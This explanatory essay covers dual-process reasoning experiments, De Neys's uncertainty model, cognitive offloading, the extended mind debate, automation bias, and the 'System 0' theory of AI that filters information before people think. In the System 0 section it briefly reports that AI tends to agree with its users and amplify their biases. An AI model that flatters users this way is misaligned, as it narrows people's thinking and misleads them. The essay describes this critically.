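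His argument is strongest against the claim that people switch to deliberation when they need to and only then. A bookkeeper who checks every sum out of habit would catch the 10-cent error without any inkling of the right answer, but she would also check many sums that were already correct. Habit can therefore explain some correct answers, but not how people identify which problems are worth checking.

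### What people answer before they have time to deliberate

Exclusivity also implies that people who end up with the correct answer start with the tempting wrong one. Psychologists test this with the two-response paradigm, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer.

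In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) ran four such experiments online with 419 people in total. One task used base rates (how common each group is). For example, a study includes 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a randomly picked member is strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour an engineer, which the researchers counted as correct. The other task used syllogisms in which belief could conflict with logic. Each person solved eight problems of each kind. Half were control problems without such a conflict, as when the study includes 995 boxers and 5 engineers.

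The experiments differed in how they discouraged deliberation during the first answer:

- **Experiment 1 (101 people):** instructions to answer quickly, with no other constraint.
- **Experiment 2 (104 people):** a deadline of 3 seconds, about the time that a separate group needed just to read the problems and click.
- **Experiment 3 (99 people):** a pattern of four dots to hold in memory.
- **Experiment 4 (115 people):** both the deadline and the dots, with the dots to remember during the final answer as well.

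Across the four experiments, the answers to the conflict problems fell into this pattern:

| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Correct | Correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The default-interventionist model predicts the most common result, in which people's initial and final answers were both wrong. The correct final answers are harder to explain with this model, because 74.8% of them on the base-rate problems and 87.6% on the syllogisms had been correct from the start. In the remaining cases, people corrected a wrong intuition.

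Quick correct answers did not become rarer when people had to meet a deadline and remember the dots, which suggests that these answers did not come from hurried deliberation. Between the first experiment and the fourth, the proportion of answers that were correct both times rose from 27% to 33% on base rates and from 35% to 50% on syllogisms. Part of this rise could be due to selection, because the researchers discarded trials in which people missed the deadline or forgot the dots, about 17% of the total in the fourth experiment.

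Guessing is another possible explanation, since each problem offered only two options. But people who were guessing would also have got half of the control problems wrong, and participants' first answers to these were correct 93% of the time on the base-rate task and 77% on the syllogisms. The evidence against guessing is therefore stronger for the base-rate task.

The base-rate task is also much easier than the bat-and-ball problem, because a person only has to notice which number is larger. Bago and De Neys therefore ran seven two-response studies on the bat-and-ball problem (*The Smart System 1*, 2019), and again many of the people who finished with the correct answer had given it at the start. Deliberation still seems to help people justify their answers. De Neys reports that in one two-response study of reasoning, people often struggled to justify a correct first answer but could usually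 justify a correct final one.

Researchers have since extended the method beyond mathematics and logic. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *Intuitive Insight*, gave word puzzles to two groups of 100 people. Each puzzle shows three words, such as "river", "note" and "account", and asks for a fourth that combines with all of them ("bank"). People had 8 seconds for the first answer in one experiment and 6 in the other, while remembering a pattern. Most correct final answers again followed correct first ones. Participants had to type the word, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. To check whether people repeated their first answer just to be consistent, the study had a separate group answer only once. That group solved 62.5% of the puzzles, which was not significantly different from the final scores of 65.2% and 66.7% for those who answered twice. The puzzles have no built-in tempting wrong answer,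 so the results show that intuition can find a solution but not that it can resist such an error.

Beucler (2025) reports three experiments on semantic illusions, which are questions with a false detail that readers tend to miss. A well-known example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", where the false detail is Moses, since it was Noah who took them. People did not always need to deliberate to avoid the illusion, and those who fell for it were less confident than usual, even under time pressure and cognitive load.

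Experiments of this type cannot completely refute exclusivity, because dual-process theory does not specify how much time or free memory deliberation requires. A defender can always say that participants deliberated a little. De Neys accepts this, and he also accepts that deliberation helps somewhat. In one of the largest studies he cites, limiting deliberation on a wide range of classic problems lowered accuracy modestly, from 62% to 52%.

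### Competing intuitions and uncertainty

If intuition can supply both answers, the switch problem has a solution. De Neys proposes that people deliberate when their intuitions compete and neither is clearly stronger. He gives each intuition a strength between 0 and 1 and defines uncertainty, U, as:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. The closer the strengths are, the higher the uncertainty, U. People start to deliberate when U rises above a threshold and stop when it drops back below. Tracking U takes no effort, so people can do it before they start deliberating.

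The numbers below are invented for illustration, with the threshold set at 0.7.

| Person | Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Answers 10 cents without deliberating |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Starts to deliberate |
| Cara | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Answers 5 cents without deliberating |

Ben checks 10 cents and finds it is wrong. The strength of that intuition drops to 0.2, while the strength of 5 cents rises to 0.7. His uncertainty is now 1 − |0.2 − 0.7| = 0.5, which is below the threshold, so he stops and answers 5 cents. But he could also have talked himself into 10 cents. If its strength had risen to 0.95 and 5 cents had stayed at 0.6, his uncertainty would have been 0.65, and he would have stopped with the wrong answer. Deliberation can also increase uncertainty at first. If he had looked for a reason to prefer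 10 cents and found none, its strength might have fallen to 0.7, raising his uncertainty to 0.9, and he would have kept deliberating.

The three cases match the main patterns in the two-response experiments. Ann is wrong both times, Ben corrects himself and Cara is right from the start. Ann's case also fits an older finding that people who give the tempting answer to a conflict problem tend to be slower and less confident than they are on a control problem, as if they had sensed the alternative. Most studies, though not all, have found this effect.

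De Neys acknowledges that the formula is a first attempt. It gives the same uncertainty for two very weak intuitions as for two very strong ones, although a conflict between strong ones seems more worth resolving. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths. Two intuitions of strength 0.9 would then give 0.81, and two of strength 0.1 would give 0.01. But this version gives zero when a person has no intuition, which is when they have to deliberate. The original formula correctly gives U = 1 in that case.

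A more serious weakness is that the model can fit almost any result if researchers infer the strengths of the intuitions from people's answers. To test it, they have to change those strengths in advance and see whether people deliberate when the model predicts they will.

### Objections to the model

Some critics think that De Neys has rejected only an extreme form of exclusivity. Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, separates generating an answer from selecting it. Both 10 cents and 5 cents might come to mind intuitively, but a person might settle on 5 cents only after deliberating. Researchers who compare intuition with deliberation, for example in brain scans, also need a way to sort answers into the two kinds. Dewey therefore recommends asking which answers each kind of thinking is more likely to select. De Neys replied that he claims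 only that intuition can produce the correct answer, not that it always will. The two therefore disagree little, since his model allows each kind of thinking to tend to select certain answers.

Research on mindreading, the ability to work out what others believe, is a harder case for De Neys. In *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, Low, Butterfill and Michael describe experiments in which someone has a mistaken belief about where an object is. Three-year-olds correctly look towards the place where that person will search, but name the wrong place when asked. In a different task, the person is mistaken about whether two things are the same thing. Here even adults look in the wrong place, although spoken answers still improve with age. They infer that the fast process has a limit that the slow one does not share.

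Low and colleagues also doubt that conflict between intuitions starts deliberation. In one study, children bet on which of two slides a character would come down. The younger ones looked at the correct slide but bet everything on the wrong one, apparently without uncertainty. Low and colleagues propose instead that low fluency triggers deliberation (people start to deliberate when their thinking stops running smoothly, as when someone interrupts them with a question).

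De Neys answered that the eye movements support him, because they show people tracking beliefs without effort. That is true for mistaken beliefs about location, but it doesn't explain why adults' eye movements are wrong in the identity task when their spoken answers are right. His more general reply, that exclusivity may hold in some domains but people there will lack a reliable internal switch, covers this better. On fluency, he asks why thinking would become less fluent without an outside disturbance, and answers that a competing intuition disrupts it.

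Other commentators raised the case of wholly new problems. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $3.70 together and the bat costs $2.40 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is $1.30, but the correct one is 65 cents. Even someone who knows the trick has to calculate again, because 65 cents is unlikely to simply come to mind. If $1.30 has a strength of 0.8 and nothing competes with it, U is only 0.2, and De Neys's account implies that the person would never deliberate. De Neys agrees that people can reach an answer they haven't had a chance to practise only by deliberating, and that his switch can fail when the correct intuition is too weak.

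The commentators suggested that the competing intuition might be just a suspicion that the obvious answer is wrong, which people could learn from trick questions. In the example, a suspicion with a strength of 0.6 would raise U to 0.8, enough to start deliberation. The model could then still explain the switch, but exclusivity would be less of an obstacle than De Neys argued, because people could doubt the wrong answer without intuiting the correct one.

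### Recent tests

Two papers from 2025 suggest that the competing intuitions often have little to do with logic. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) studied arguments such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow, so researchers had usually classed this as a conflict between belief and logic. But under time pressure, people accepted abstract arguments of this invalid form as often as valid ones. They had no intuition that the logic was wrong. The conflict arose when the conclusion was absurd, as in "humans are flowers", because it seemed to follow but was plainly false. Kosourikhina and Handley conclude that any two conflicting intuitions are enough, even if neither is correct.

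A shortcut called matching may explain why these arguments seem valid. People who use it accept a conclusion that repeats the terms of the premises and reject one that negates them. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which matching affected how believable people found a conclusion even when none of the arguments was valid. The shortcut gives the right answer for many valid arguments, so it could account for some of the quick correct responses to syllogisms in the two-response experiments, though not for those to the base-rate or bat-and-ball problems. When Handley and others raised this objection in 2023, De Neys replied that people have practised the relevant principles too often for their intuitions to be right purely by accident, but he agreed that only experiments could settle the question.

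*Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation*, a preprint, comes closest to testing the uncertainty model directly. Its 263 participants judged probabilities in base-rate problems under six conditions. Some descriptions suggested one group, while others suggested both, so that the stereotypes themselves conflicted. As conflict increased, people took longer, felt less confident and made more use of the base rates. All three results fit the uncertainty model. But the network model that Forst and Glöckner tested also predicts slower and less confident answers when the evidence conflicts, without assuming a switch to a different kind of thinking.

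Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, looked for such a switch in two-response data. They compared six models in which evidence for the correct and the wrong answer builds up until one reaches a limit. The simplest model used the same settings for the first and the final answer. In others the settings could change between answers, sometimes depending on the person's initial confidence. The simplest model best fit about 70% of people, while one of the confidence-based models did better for a minority. These preliminary results suggest that most people continue the same process when they think again, as Forst and Glöckner found with a different task.

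Researchers also disagree about whether uncertainty is enough to trigger deliberation or must also feel unpleasant. Cortial, Prado and Caparos, in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, give emotion a central role in triggering deliberation. PsyPost's *Why thinking hard feels bad* describes a proposal of this kind, in which doubt is an unpleasant emotion related to confusion and anxiety, and people deliberate to escape it. De Neys holds that people consciously notice their uncertainty but need not find it unpleasant. An experiment could test the two views by reducing the unpleasant feeling without changing the relative strength of the competing intuitions. People should then deliberate less if the feeling is the trigger, and as much as before if it is not.

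All these accounts concern internal triggers. Instructions, feedback and other people's disagreement can also start deliberation, and many commentators wanted the model to include them. De Neys agreed and suggested that these cues might lower the threshold or change the strength of an intuition.

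## Cognitive offloading and the extended mind

Someone who doubts an intuition can think harder, or she can get help by writing the problem down, using a calculator or asking a person who knows. Psychologists and philosophers had several concepts for this kind of help long before anyone proposed a System 0 or a System 3.

Cognitive offloading means using an action or a tool to reduce the mental effort of a task. The extended mind is the thesis that an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind, not only a tool for it. In transactive memory, couples and teams divide up what they remember and keep track of who knows what. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when other evidence shows it is wrong. Because these concepts concern different questions, more than one can apply to the same aid.

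| Aid | Cognitive offloading | Extended mind | Transactive memory | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping list | Yes, since writing saves remembering | Unlikely, since most people use a list once and throw it away | No, since it involves only one person | No, since a list automates nothing |
| Pocket calculator | Yes | Possibly, if its owner always carries and trusts it | No | Possible, if she accepts an absurd total after a typing error |
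| Colleague who remembers names | Yes, in a loose sense | Only with unusual trust and dependence | Yes | No, since the colleague is a person |
| Autopilot | Yes | Doubtful, since it can fly without the pilot's thinking | No | Yes, if the pilot follows it against her other instruments |

### How people decide what to offload

In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define offloading as using physical action to change what a person must process in a task, so that the task takes less mental effort. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder.

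Offloading can also save time. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe research on the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about a second mentally but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often rotate a shape to find out whether it will fit, not only to position it.

Reminders take some effort to set, so people choose what to write down. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, asked people to learn pairs of words and let them save some of the pairs on a computer. Participants saved the most difficult pairs. Choosing these pairs requires people to predict what they will forget, and these predictions can be wrong.

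Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, measured how well people choose between relying on memory and setting reminders. Their 164 participants dragged 15 numbered circles off a screen in order. Most circles went to the bottom edge, but five briefly appeared in a colour that matched another edge, and participants had to drag them to that edge when their turn came. Participants could memorize the correct edge or immediately move the circle near it as a reminder, much as people leave an umbrella by the front door.

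Each coloured circle that a participant moved correctly from memory earned 10 points. With reminders it earned less, between 2 and 9 points depending on the round. The best choice depends on how accurate a person is each way. If m is her accuracy from memory and r her accuracy with reminders, the two options are equally good when a reminder pays v points, where:

r × v = 10 × m

v = 10m / r

Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders earns the same either way, on average, when each circle is worth 6 points with reminders. If she uses reminders when each circle is worth only 5, she averages 5 points per circle instead of the 6 she could have earned from memory.

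Half of the participants received training. Before each of five practice rounds, they predicted how well they would score from memory, and afterwards they learned their actual score and whether they had underestimated themselves.

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory | 65% | 70% |
| Correct with reminders | 97% | 97% |
| What people expected to get right from memory | 47% | 59% |
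| Break-even value of a reminder | 6.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Value at which people were actually indifferent | 5.1 points | 6.3 points |

Both groups underestimated their memory and used too many reminders, but training halved the excess, from 1.6 points to 0.8. A second experiment with 416 people replicated this and showed that making predictions without feedback did not help. The effect is modest and may depend on motivation. In an earlier study, similar training made people better judges of their memory without changing how they used reminders, but Ngai and Gilbert used a more sensitive version of the task and paid a bonus to the top-scoring half.

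Low confidence in their memory can't be the only reason people use too many reminders. The review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes an experiment in which one group had easy practice rounds and positive feedback. This group became overconfident about their memory but still set more reminders than they needed. People probably also overuse reminders to avoid the effort of remembering, which fits the idea of the cognitive miser.

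*Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (Gilbert, 2024) combines these findings in a simple mathematical model. Anything a person holds in memory takes up limited space that could hold something else. Setting a reminder takes a small physical effort, but there is practically no limit to how many a person can set. People weigh the memory space and the effort against the value of remembering. The model therefore implies that they will offload more when they have more to remember, when the information is valuable and when their memory is poor.

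The model also reproduces an unexpected experimental result. In *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, Chiu and Gilbert (2023) found that people set fewer reminders when setting them took more effort. They had not expected this effect to be strongest when people had a moderate amount to remember. A plausible explanation is that people with little to remember can manage without reminders, and people with a lot need them whatever the effort, so a little extra effort matters most in between. Because the model came after the experiment, reproducing this result is weaker evidence for the model than predicting it would have been.

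The model does not specify whether people do this weighing intuitively or deliberately. Someone who saves a phone number out of habit has offloaded it with hardly any thought, while someone who plans a week of medication reminders may deliberate at length. Using an aid therefore does not by itself show which type of thinking led to it.

### Transactive memory and the Google effect

People also rely on each other's memories. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory in the 1980s to describe how couples do this. One partner might remember birthdays and the other when the car needs a service. Neither has to remember everything, as long as each knows which things the other remembers. People do the same at work, as when a manager relies on a colleague to remember clients' names.

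In 1991 Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested the idea with 118 people who had been dating for at least three months. Some did a memory task with their own partner and others with a stranger from another couple. The real couples remembered more than the pairs of strangers when no topics were assigned, but less when the experimenters assigned topics to each person, such as food to one and history to the other. The assignments had apparently disrupted a division of topics that the couples already had, although they may never have discussed it.

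A colleague differs from a shopping list in ways that offloading doesn't capture. She can volunteer a name before anyone asks or admit that she isn't sure, and she may depend on the manager for something in return.

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner proposed in 2011 that the internet had become a transactive memory partner for its users. In one of their experiments, people typed trivia into a computer, such as "an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain". Those who believed the computer would erase the facts later recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another, the computer saved the facts in named folders, and people remembered the folders better than the facts. The tendency to forget information one expects to find again became known as the Google effect.

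The replication record is mixed. Sparrow and colleagues also reported that people were slower to name the colour of printed words such as "Google" after difficult trivia questions, and took this as a sign that the questions had made them think of computers. In 2018 a large project led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated this experiment and did not find the effect. That failure doesn't bear directly on the result about saving and erasing. Schooler and Storm reproduced that result in 2021, but only when participants had first seen that the computer saved files reliably.

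The condition makes sense, because people have little reason to forget something if they may not get it back. It also suggests that the effect is an ordinary consequence of offloading. Despite the name, participants in these recall experiments saved files and did not search the web. Saving can also help people remember other things. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* cites a study in which people who saved one list of words learned the next more easily. Gilbert's model reproduces both effects, because an item that no longer has to be held in memory leaves space for another.

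Searching online may also change how much people think they know. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) had some participants look up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, while others did not use the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as the weather. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful.

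One explanation is that people who had searched were counting what they could look up as something they knew. To test this, the researchers showed people brain scans with different amounts of activity and asked which would best match their own brain while they answered such questions. Those who had searched chose scans with more activity, which suggests that they really did overestimate what was in their heads.

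AI advice can have a similar effect. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. In a study of 300 people, they randomly chose who would receive an AI-written plan. Those who received one became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

### Otto's notebook

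If the internet is part of people's minds, they are not mistaken when they confuse it with their own knowledge. Clark and Chalmers argue that some external objects are part of the mind. Their main example compares two people who want to visit an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there too.

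The argument runs as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide what she did.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in a person's life, not because of where it is.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory does for her.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.
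5. The entry is outside his body, so part of Otto's mind is outside his body.

The second step applies the parity principle, which holds that something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it works in a way that people would readily count as thinking had it happened in the head. Excluding the notebook just because it is outside the skull would assume the point in dispute.

Most objections Clark and Chalmers consider concern the third step. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, and he can't read it in the shower. But Inga can't use her memory when asleep and may lose access to it when drunk. Another objection is that Otto has to see the entry, whereas Inga simply remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that this difference affects what remembering feels like, not whether the information guides action.

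Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto who is physically identical to him but once wrote the museum's address in his notebook as 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. Since the two men are identical, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the difference between their beliefs must lie in the notebooks. A critic could answer that both men have the same belief, that the museum is at the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers regard this as needlessly complicated, because nobody explains Inga's walk to the museum by her beliefs about her memory.

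They don't think that every written note is part of a mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a clear case:

- He rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the last condition, since people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. An ordinary shopping list does not meet the first, because its owner may use it for one trip and shop from memory the next week. The colleague who remembers names could qualify in principle, since Clark and Chalmers suggest that some of a person's beliefs might be stored in a secretary, an accountant or an unusually close partner. In 1998, they thought the internet would usually fail several of the conditions.

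The calculator differs from Otto's notebook because it works something out instead of storing a belief. The philosopher Brie Gertler therefore divides the argument into one part about processing and another about beliefs like Otto's, and she considers the second more contentious. A person could accept that a calculator she always carries does some of her thinking but deny that a notebook contains any of her beliefs.

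### The objection that connection is not membership

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that two things can be coupled, meaning that they affect each other closely and regularly, without one being part of the other. Nerve cells, for example, make muscles contract but are not part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa use the name "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled. They open the paper with a joke about it, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accept that Otto and his notebook are coupled, but deny that this makes one part of the other.

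They think that whether something is part of a mind depends on what kind of process goes on inside it, so deciding requires a "mark of the cognitive", a property that separates thinking from everything else. The first of their two proposed requirements is that thinking must involve some content whose meaning does not come from convention. The word "dog" means what it does because English speakers use it that way, but nobody had to agree on what a thought about a dog would mean. Otto's notebook contains only words, so by this requirement no thinking takes place in it.

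Adams and Aizawa's second requirement is that the process must work the way processes in the brain do. They argue that DVD players, phones and computers process information on different principles from the brain, and that this is why only the brain can handle language or recognize faces in varied conditions. These examples are out of date, because phones now recognize faces and AI models handle language. Adams and Aizawa could still maintain that such devices do these tasks differently from the brain, but they can no longer infer this from what the devices cannot do.

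In a reply published alongside their chapter, Clark argues that they have mistaken the question. No single nerve cell in a monkey's brain thinks about a pattern, yet the cell is part of a system that does. Similarly, a notebook does not have to think to be part of a system that thinks. Clark also denies that he and Chalmers accept just any coupling, since most of their article is about which kinds are close enough. He adds that even with an agreed mark of the cognitive, one would still need some fact about coupling to determine whose mind a part belongs to.

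Clark also questions the requirement about content. People can solve a logic problem by imagining overlapping circles, and the overlap has its meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains what circles on paper mean, and perhaps why people came to imagine them, but not what gives the mental image its meaning. Likewise, nobody could have pictured a car before someone invented cars, but that doesn't make the meaning of the mental picture a convention.

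Other philosophers have defended Clark and Chalmers. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, answers both the charge of fallacy and the complaint that the theory lacks a mark of the cognitive. Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the charge, but they think it raises a good question about when thinking spreads across a person and an object. They suggest that the two together must take responsibility for what their activity means. Otto might meet this condition if he corrects a wrong address when he finds one.

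The charge of fallacy does not apply to the argument as Clark and Chalmers state it, because they infer that the notebook is part of Otto's mind from the role it plays, not just from its connection to him. The third step is still open to doubt, because notebook entries stay as Otto wrote them, while Inga's memories blend with one another and change as she learns more. Whether this difference matters depends on what one thinks a mind is, and Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no established theory of that.

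### Complementarity and degrees of integration

The philosopher John Sutton sees this difference as a reason to use a notebook. According to his complementarity principle, an external aid doesn't have to resemble anything in the brain to be part of a thinking system, and it is often useful because it works differently. Most people can't multiply 3,567 by 5,674 in their heads, but they can get the answer, 20,239,158, with pencil and paper because the written figures stay in place. Wheeler, following Sutton, calls the arguments from parity the first wave of extended-mind theory and those from complementarity the second.

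Complementarity cannot replace the parity principle as a test, because too many things complement the brain. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, therefore replaces the search for a strict boundary with eight dimensions along which a person and an aid can be more or less closely integrated. The table applies them to a handwritten shopping list and a calculator that an accountant has used for years.

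| Dimension | What it concerns | Shopping list | Accountant's calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Which way information passes, and how often | Onto the paper and back | Back and forth during a calculation |
| Reliability | Whether the aid is available when needed | High, unless she leaves it at home | High, while the battery lasts |
| Durability | How long and how often the person uses it | One trip | Daily for years |
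| Trust | Whether the person assumes that it is right | High, because she wrote it | High, from long experience |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention it takes to use | Very little | Little, after practice |
| Informational transparency | How easily the person understands it | Easily | Easily |
| Individualization | How far it is tailored to the person | Closely | Hardly at all |
| Transformation | How far using it changes the person's own abilities | Hardly at all | Possibly a good deal |

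Neither aid is more integrated than the other in every respect. Describing them this way is more informative than classing one as part of the mind and the other as not, but Heersmink doesn't specify how to combine the dimensions or how high an aid has to score. Anyone who uses these dimensions to argue that a technology is part of the mind has to add a threshold. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) do this in *Before You Think* when they treat System 0 as an extension of the mind because it scores well on several dimensions at once.

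Generative AI fits the original conditions less well than Otto's notebook does. A phone with a chatbot is nearly always at hand, and some people accept its answers automatically. But the chatbot composes new text that its user has never seen or accepted before. If prior acceptance is required, the answer becomes the user's belief only once she has read and accepted it. If it isn't, she might already believe things that the chatbot has not yet written, which is much less plausible than Clark and Chalmers's claim about Otto.

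Clark does not think extending the mind is inherently good or bad, according to New Scientist. He worries that people who extend their minds with generative AI and other online services will be vulnerable if those services become unavailable, for instance in a power cut.

### Automation bias

An aid can also cause trouble while it is working. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he accepts its contents automatically, so he would probably not notice if somebody changed them. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* reports that when experimenters secretly added items to information people had stored externally, people rarely noticed and often came to remember the added items as if they had been there all along.

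The risk is greater with an aid that gives recommendations. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. This shortcut is a heuristic in Kahneman's sense. A pilot answers the easier question of whether the warning light is on instead of whether an engine is on fire.

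Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. All participants could see the ordinary instruments, which were always correct. Some also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, usually but not always correctly. Participants with the computer missed events when it failed to point them out (errors of omission) and followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted (errors of commission). Participants without the computer did better at monitoring.

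According to *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, underconfidence is a known cause of automation bias and also leads people to set too many reminders. In the first of Colombatto and colleagues' studies, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan for each event. Those who chose to see it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI.

The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who used the plans wrote more detailed answers, but they didn't check the AI's text thoroughly and missed key information. This resembles an error of omission, except that no instrument showed what was missing, so people had to notice it from their own knowledge of how to organize a camping trip or a dinner. When people have neither contrary evidence nor relevant knowledge, accepting an aid's output is epistemic deference rather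 than automation bias, as when a patient believes a doctor's diagnosis.

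## System 0 and AI that filters information before people think

A person who asks an AI to plan a camping trip can read the plan and look for gaps, but it is harder to notice what an app has left out before she starts choosing. According to Communications of the ACM, the Italian psychologist Giuseppe Riva encountered this problem when he and a colleague were looking for a restaurant in Los Angeles. Google Maps showed them very different suggestions because it had tailored each map to its user's past behaviour. Whether they followed their instincts or compared the options carefully, they were choosing from lists that software had already shortened.

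Riva and his co-authors use the name System 0 for AI that selects and shapes information before Systems 1 and 2 engage. They also claim that such AI is becoming part of its users' minds. That claim needs different evidence from the claim that AI filters information, and the case for it is much weaker.

### How the idea developed

Massimo Chiriatti, who works for the computer company Lenovo, introduced the idea of System 0 in 2021, according to his later co-authors. FBK Magazine connects it with his book *Incoscienza Artificiale* ("Artificial Unconsciousness"). In *Artificial unconsciousness*, an article on the same theme, Chiriatti compares an artificial neural network that tries to produce a text with a human one. He argues that people can govern AI only if they understand how it adds a new dimension to thinking.

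Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) presented the idea to psychologists in a two-page article, *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*. They proposed that the many AI systems a person deals with collectively form "a distinct psychological system" alongside Kahneman's System 1 and System 2.

In *System 0*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) argued that AI meets the main conditions for being an extension of the mind. They also described the paradox that AI can expand what people are able to do and still narrow their thinking, because it tends to agree with its users and can amplify biases. One of their remedies is AI that challenges the user's views.

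In June 2026, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues published the fullest version of the theory, which is also darker than earlier versions. They argue that AI can bring other people's aims into a person's thinking, which they call cognitive colonization.

### What the "0" means

System 0 is numbered zero because it comes before a person's own thinking. AI selects or composes the material, and the person then reacts to it intuitively, deliberates about it, or both. Chiriatti and colleagues call System 0 a "preprocessor", an artificial layer beneath both kinds of thinking.

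System 0 comes before Systems 1 and 2 only in particular judgments, not in thinking as a whole. Someone who opens a map to find a restaurant has already become hungry and decided to eat out, so Systems 1 and 2 have been at work. Her choice of restaurant then becomes data that affects the next list the map shows. Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, describes System 0 as a continuous feedback loop between algorithms and behaviour, and such a loop has no first step.

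In 2024 the "0" also marked AI as something less than a cognitive system, even when it is part of a mind. Chiriatti and his co-authors held that AI does not understand anything, at least not yet, and that its sentences have meaning because people share a language, not because the AI understands what it writes. Adams and Aizawa excluded Otto's notebook from his mind on similar grounds, but Chiriatti and his co-authors concluded that AI can be part of a mind. By 2026 they still found the point about understanding reasonable, but set it aside as contested.

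Tyler Brooke-Wilson, a philosopher at Yale, told Communications of the ACM that he would prefer "System Beta" to "System 0", to show that the activity happens outside human cognition. Elizabeth Churchill, who studies how people interact with computers, thinks "0" is apt because it suggests the bodily signals that come before thought, such as hunger and pain, which also affect decisions, sometimes badly. She gives the example of a person with a broken toe, who would naturally walk on the side of his foot and might strain his hip. She imagines a boot with AI, trained on thousands of similar fractures, that could nudge him towards a gait that helps him heal better.

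Churchill means this as an analogy, but *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) uses the name System 0 for the body's own fast processes, which come before cognition. It uses System 3 for the collective intelligence of a society. Both meanings differ from those used by Riva and by Shaw and Nave.

### One search at three levels

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues define System 0 at three levels: what the software does, how it fits into a person's thinking, and how it affects what that person knows. Their example is the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results.

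Suppose Maria has back pain and searches for what to do. The summary above the search results recommends that she keep moving and lists three exercises. She does the exercises and never opens the pages below.

| Level | Definition | In Maria's search |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Software uses data about the person's behaviour, arranges information before she deliberates, and adapts to her responses | The software composes the summary before she has seen a single page, draws on her earlier searches, and records that she clicked on nothing |
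| Psychological | The person relies on the AI by habit and trusts it, and its output feels like her own thought | She always reads the summary first, and "keep moving" soon feels like something she simply knows |
| Epistemic | AI has already filtered, ranked and framed what the person can learn | She never sees the page that advises anyone with numb legs to call a doctor |

The characteristic feature of the computational level is "anticipatory personalization", in which software predicts what a person will want and steers them towards it. At the psychological level, it is "adaptive invisibility", in which people notice the software less as it fits better into their routines. At the epistemic level, it is "automation of relevance judgment", in which an algorithm, rather than the person, determines what deserves attention.

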